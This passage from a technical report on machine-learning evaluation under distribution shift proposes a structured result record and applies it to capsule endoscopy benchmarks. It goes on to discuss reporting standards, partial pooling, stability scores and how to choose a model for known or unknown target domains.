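Researchers could test whether recording the type of shift helps by hiding one target at a time. They would choose a model for that target once by its average score on all the other targets, and again by its average on only those with a similar shift profile. They would then calculate how many points each choice falls short of the best model on the hidden target. In case 1, choosing between A and B by the overall average loses 4.5 points per target, and choosing by targets of the same type loses none. In case 2, both methods lose 4.5 points. If real benchmarks mostly resemble case 2, recording the type of shift is not worth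 the effort.

### The result record

The following record combines the measurements from earlier sections. It is a proposal, not an existing standard.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, base architecture, tuning procedure and decision threshold |
| Training source and known exposure | Training data, and any known contact with the target's examples, source or format |
| Target | Dataset, version, split, number of examples and metric |
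| Domain relation | Grade from 1 to 4, how the difference arose, and any other documented differences |
| Shift profile | Changes in class frequencies, inputs and P(Y\|X), each with its direction, method and interval, or "unknown" |
| Score | Average over training runs, with an interval |
| Target-trained reference | Score of the same kind of model trained on the target |
| Rank agreement | Rho or tau with each other target, the number of models, and the points lost by choosing the other target's winner |

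The model field needs to include the base architecture and tuning because these can matter more than the method under study. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last updated in 2025), a revised version of the WhyShift paper, compared 45 methods on 172 pairs of distributions and found that methods designed to resist shifts did no better than ordinary ones. For methods that train for the worst case within a set of possible distributions, the underlying model and its settings had a bigger effect than how the researchers defined the set.

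The last field includes the points lost, because rank alone can mislead. Among the 11 configurations that Hanson and Jha trained on CV2024, the one with the best AUROC on CV2024 came fifth on Galar but scored only 0.007 below the best there. The one with the best MCC on CV2024 came tenth on Galar and scored 0.053 below the best, which is most of the 0.072 range between the highest and lowest scores.

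### A record for the capsule endoscopy targets

Here is a record for Swin-B/384, the model that ranked first on Kvasir-Capsule. Hanson and Jha started from weights pretrained only on general images and fine-tuned the whole network on Kvasir-Capsule for 25 epochs without augmentation. The scores are macro F1 on the eight shared classes. A blank means the paper's main text gives no value.

| Field | Kvasir-Capsule | CV2024 test set | Galar |
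|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Bærum Hospital, Norway | AIIMS, Delhi | Two sites in and near Dresden |
| Capsule system | Olympus Endocapsule 10 | | Olympus Endocapsule 10 and three PillCam systems |
| Domain relation | Grade 1: other videos from the same collection | Grade 2: another site | Grade 2: other sites |
| Change in class frequencies | | | |
| Change in inputs | | | |
| Change in P(Y\|X) | | | |
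| Score | 0.312 | 0.190 | |
| Target-trained reference | 0.312 | 0.260 (different training recipe) | |
| Rank among 11 models | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Rho with Kvasir-Capsule | 0.57 between folds (−0.04 to 0.87) | 0.19 (−0.46 to 0.71) | 0.70 (0.17 to 0.92) |
| Rho with CV2024 | 0.19 (−0.46 to 0.71) | – | 0.26 (−0.40 to 0.75) |

The intervals come from Fisher's transformation and cover 95%. The two scores are averages over three seeds.

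The whole shift profile is blank, although these are among the better-documented datasets in this report. The class-frequency row would be easy to fill, since Hanson and Jha publish how common each class is. Filling it would also show that Galar's class mix is artificial and unlike what any clinic would see. Hanson and Jha took at most 500 frames per class, so seven classes each make up 14% of the 3,560 frames, and foreign bodies make up under 2%. To fill the P(Y|X) row, doctors would have to relabel a sample of frames from each target under Kvasir-Capsule's rules.

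The target-trained reference for CV2024 is rough because that model, despite having the same architecture, also used staged fine-tuning, augmentation and extra sampling of rare classes, and its training data included Kvasir-Capsule frames. If the comparison were fair, training on CV2024 would have recovered 0.070 of the 0.122 that Swin-B/384 lost, and the remaining 0.052 would be due to CV2024 being harder. Galar has no target-trained reference because Hanson and Jha used it only for testing.

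Kvasir-Capsule and Galar may produce similar model rankings because both used an Olympus capsule, but this is only a hypothesis. Hanson and Jha do not report which capsules recorded the CV2024 test frames, so some of those frames could also come from the Olympus capsule. Kvasir-Capsule and Galar also both come from European clinics, and their closer agreement could be chance. A direct test would rank the 11 models separately on Galar's Olympus frames and its PillCam frames, with the same number of frames and the same mix of classes in each group. If the hypothesis is right, the Olympus ranking should agree more closely with Kvasir-Capsule's than the PillCam ranking does.

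### Existing proposals and their adoption

Several existing proposals cover part of this record. Hupkes and colleagues turned GenBench's five axes into an *evaluation card*, a grid on which researchers mark where each experiment belongs. Their website generates the card for researchers to include in a paper. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (2023) includes a card that classifies the shift in a translation benchmark as covariate, because the inputs change while the task stays the same. This classification is a reasonable judgement based on the benchmark's design rather than a measurement.

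Liu and colleagues argue that a finding about algorithms holds only for the kinds of shift researchers tested it on, and that they should name those kinds. WhyShift does this by reporting the share of each performance loss that comes from concept shift. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark of models that imitate engineering simulations, instead reports the size of its shifts, with an easy, a medium and a hard shift for each dataset. It checks these grades with a distance calculated from the simulation outputs, because differences in the input settings alone can be misleading. Hanson and Jha call for researchers to report how stable rankings are across several independent targets, which would fill the last field of the record.

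More general reporting schemes cover shifts less. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes short evaluation summaries to make results easier to reproduce and understand and to improve accountability. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice and provides a longer list of what to report. The list includes data splits, hold-out sets and contamination, but its main items don't include the type of shift or the agreement between rankings.

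None of these proposals seems to be in wide use. It is unclear how many papers include a GenBench card, and Reuel and colleagues say that most reporting formats have not been implemented. Their own system is running, and they used it to audit about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. The typical benchmark had documentation for 10.7% of the fields they checked. Evaluators who leave out the prompt or the sampling temperature are unlikely to measure concept shift without a strong incentive.

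Reuel and colleagues try to reduce the work by having software collect the information from existing sources. Such software could fill in the model, target and metric, and perhaps some of the domain relation, but not a shift profile that nobody has measured.

The audit also found that when several organizations reported results on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Many leads between models are smaller than this threshold. A table for testing interactions should therefore use scores from one team, or at least from one testing procedure.

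### Sparse data and mixed shifts

An index with a separate cell for every combination of domain relation and shift profile would be mostly empty. Four grades of domain relation and three kinds of shift, each present or absent, make 4 × 2³ = 32 cells. Filling each cell with four target datasets would take 128 datasets for a single task.

Evaluators can get more out of sparse data by *partial pooling*, which pulls the estimate for a rarely tested type towards the overall average:

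estimated lead = w × (average lead on this type) + (1 − w) × (average lead overall), where w = nu² / (nu² + v²).

Here n is the number of targets of this type, u is the standard deviation of the true average leads between types, and v is the standard deviation between targets of the same type. Suppose u is 3 points, v is 6 points and the overall lead is zero. A lead of 14 points on a single target then gives an estimate of only 2.8 points for its type, while the same average lead over four targets gives an estimate of 7. The formula thus limits how much one extreme result can change the estimate for its type.

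Mixed shifts are a more serious difficulty, because most real targets combine several changes. These changes are hard to separate even when researchers design the shifts themselves. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) creates "soft" and "hard" shifts in seven datasets by selecting examples according to a physical variable, such as the age of a concrete sample. When the variable is one of the model's inputs, the soft version is a pure covariate shift. In a dataset of simulated aircraft engines, however, the selection depends on the type of fault, which is not an input. If engines with the same sensor readings wear out at different rates under different faults, changing the mix of faults also changes P(Y|X). In two of the seven datasets, the hard version mainly changes P(Y|X). The paper therefore uses "hard" only as a grade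 of severity.

A profile with several entries can describe a mixed shift better than a single label, but the effects of two changes on a ranking do not necessarily add up. To check whether they do, an evaluator needs targets with neither change, with each change alone, and with both. Controlled splits of one dataset are the most practical way to get these targets.

### The appeal of one number

Most readers would rather have one score than a record with eight fields. As a compromise, Navarro and colleagues give driving models two scores, one for *quality* and one for *stability*. To measure stability under a chosen shift, they divide a model's error under a random split by its error under the shift. They do this for each of five metrics, once for familiar scenes and once for test scenes. They then take the geometric mean of the two ratios for each metric and average the results over the metrics.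 A score of 1 means no change overall.

On BackgroundAgents, the error in MTR's predicted final positions rose by 21% from familiar scenes to test scenes. Its stability score was still 0.991, the highest of the four main models, which would lead a reader to conclude that the shift hardly affected it. The score stayed high because a 39% fall in MTR's collision rate offset the larger position error in the average. Without the collision metric, its stability would be about 0.93. The collision rate probably fell because the researchers had removed background road users from the test scenes, which left fewer to collide with.

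A single score also depends on which questions the benchmark includes. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared several ways of selecting benchmark questions, which produced very different mixes of subjects. Models' ranks differed significantly in 53.3% of the comparisons in English and 54.4% in Korean. Some pairs of models swapped places, and the model a user would select changed, even when the overall leaderboard looked similar.

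An average still works well as a headline score if evaluators also publish the score for each target, so that readers can calculate an average that suits their needs.

### Choosing a model for a known target

A team that knows its target domain should label a random sample from it and score the candidate models on that sample, using the metric and threshold it will use in practice. The candidates should include some models that ranked lower on the source domain, because of cases like FocalNet-Base.

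The labels also help with tuning. When Liu and colleagues tested Californian income models on data from Puerto Rico, three ways of choosing settings with Californian data gave similar accuracy. Choosing settings with Puerto Rican data improved both the tree ensembles and the methods that train for a worst case. The team should use separate examples for tuning and for the final comparison. Otherwise, the models with the most settings to tune will have an unfair advantage.

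Once only two models remain, the team can label only the inputs on which the models disagree. If the difference in accuracy is smaller than its standard error, the team may as well pick the cheaper or faster model.

If the team can label extra examples for training, targeted selection may work better than random selection. Liu and colleagues found that adding 250 Puerto Rican examples from the group with the largest concept shift helped more than adding 250 random ones. Such a sample is unsuitable for scoring because it does not represent the whole target.

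### Choosing a model for a known kind of shift

Sometimes a team knows what will change but has no data from the target. If only the class frequencies will change, the team can estimate each model's accuracy on the target by multiplying the model's accuracy within each class by the expected frequency of that class and adding the results. The same method works for a change in the proportions of known subgroups.

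For other kinds of shift, the team should look for at least four targets that underwent the same change in the same direction, and check whether the leads are consistent. Suppose A led B by 6, 4, 7 and 3 points on four such targets. If leads are roughly normally distributed, the chance that B will lead on the next target is about 5%. Leads of 14, 1, 6 and −1 also average 5 points, but the chance that B will lead next is more than 25%. In the second case, the team should rely little on the shift type to predict which model will lead, and should test both models as soon as it has target data.

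### Choosing a model without knowing the target

A developer whose customers will use a model in many unknown settings has to choose the model based on results on other targets. The average score is one guide, but it can hide a large loss on one target, where loss is the best score on that target minus the model's own score. The table shows three made-up models.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Average | Largest loss |
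|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **90** | 60 | **80** | 76.7 | 12 |
| Model B | 84 | 70 | 76 | 76.7 | **6** |
| Model C | 80 | **72** | 70 | 74.0 | 10 |

A and B have the same average, but B is the safer choice because it is never more than six points behind the best model. Similarly, Swin-B/384 is a sensible default for an unknown endoscopy clinic because it never ranked below fifth on the three targets.

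Both measures depend on which targets the developer includes. Three nearly identical datasets would count three times in the average, and the largest loss could come from a target unlike any data the customers have. The 2020 recommender study suggests picking datasets that differ in their characteristics and in how much data they have for each user. For other tasks, the domain relation and shift profile could help a developer choose targets that differ in realistic ways.
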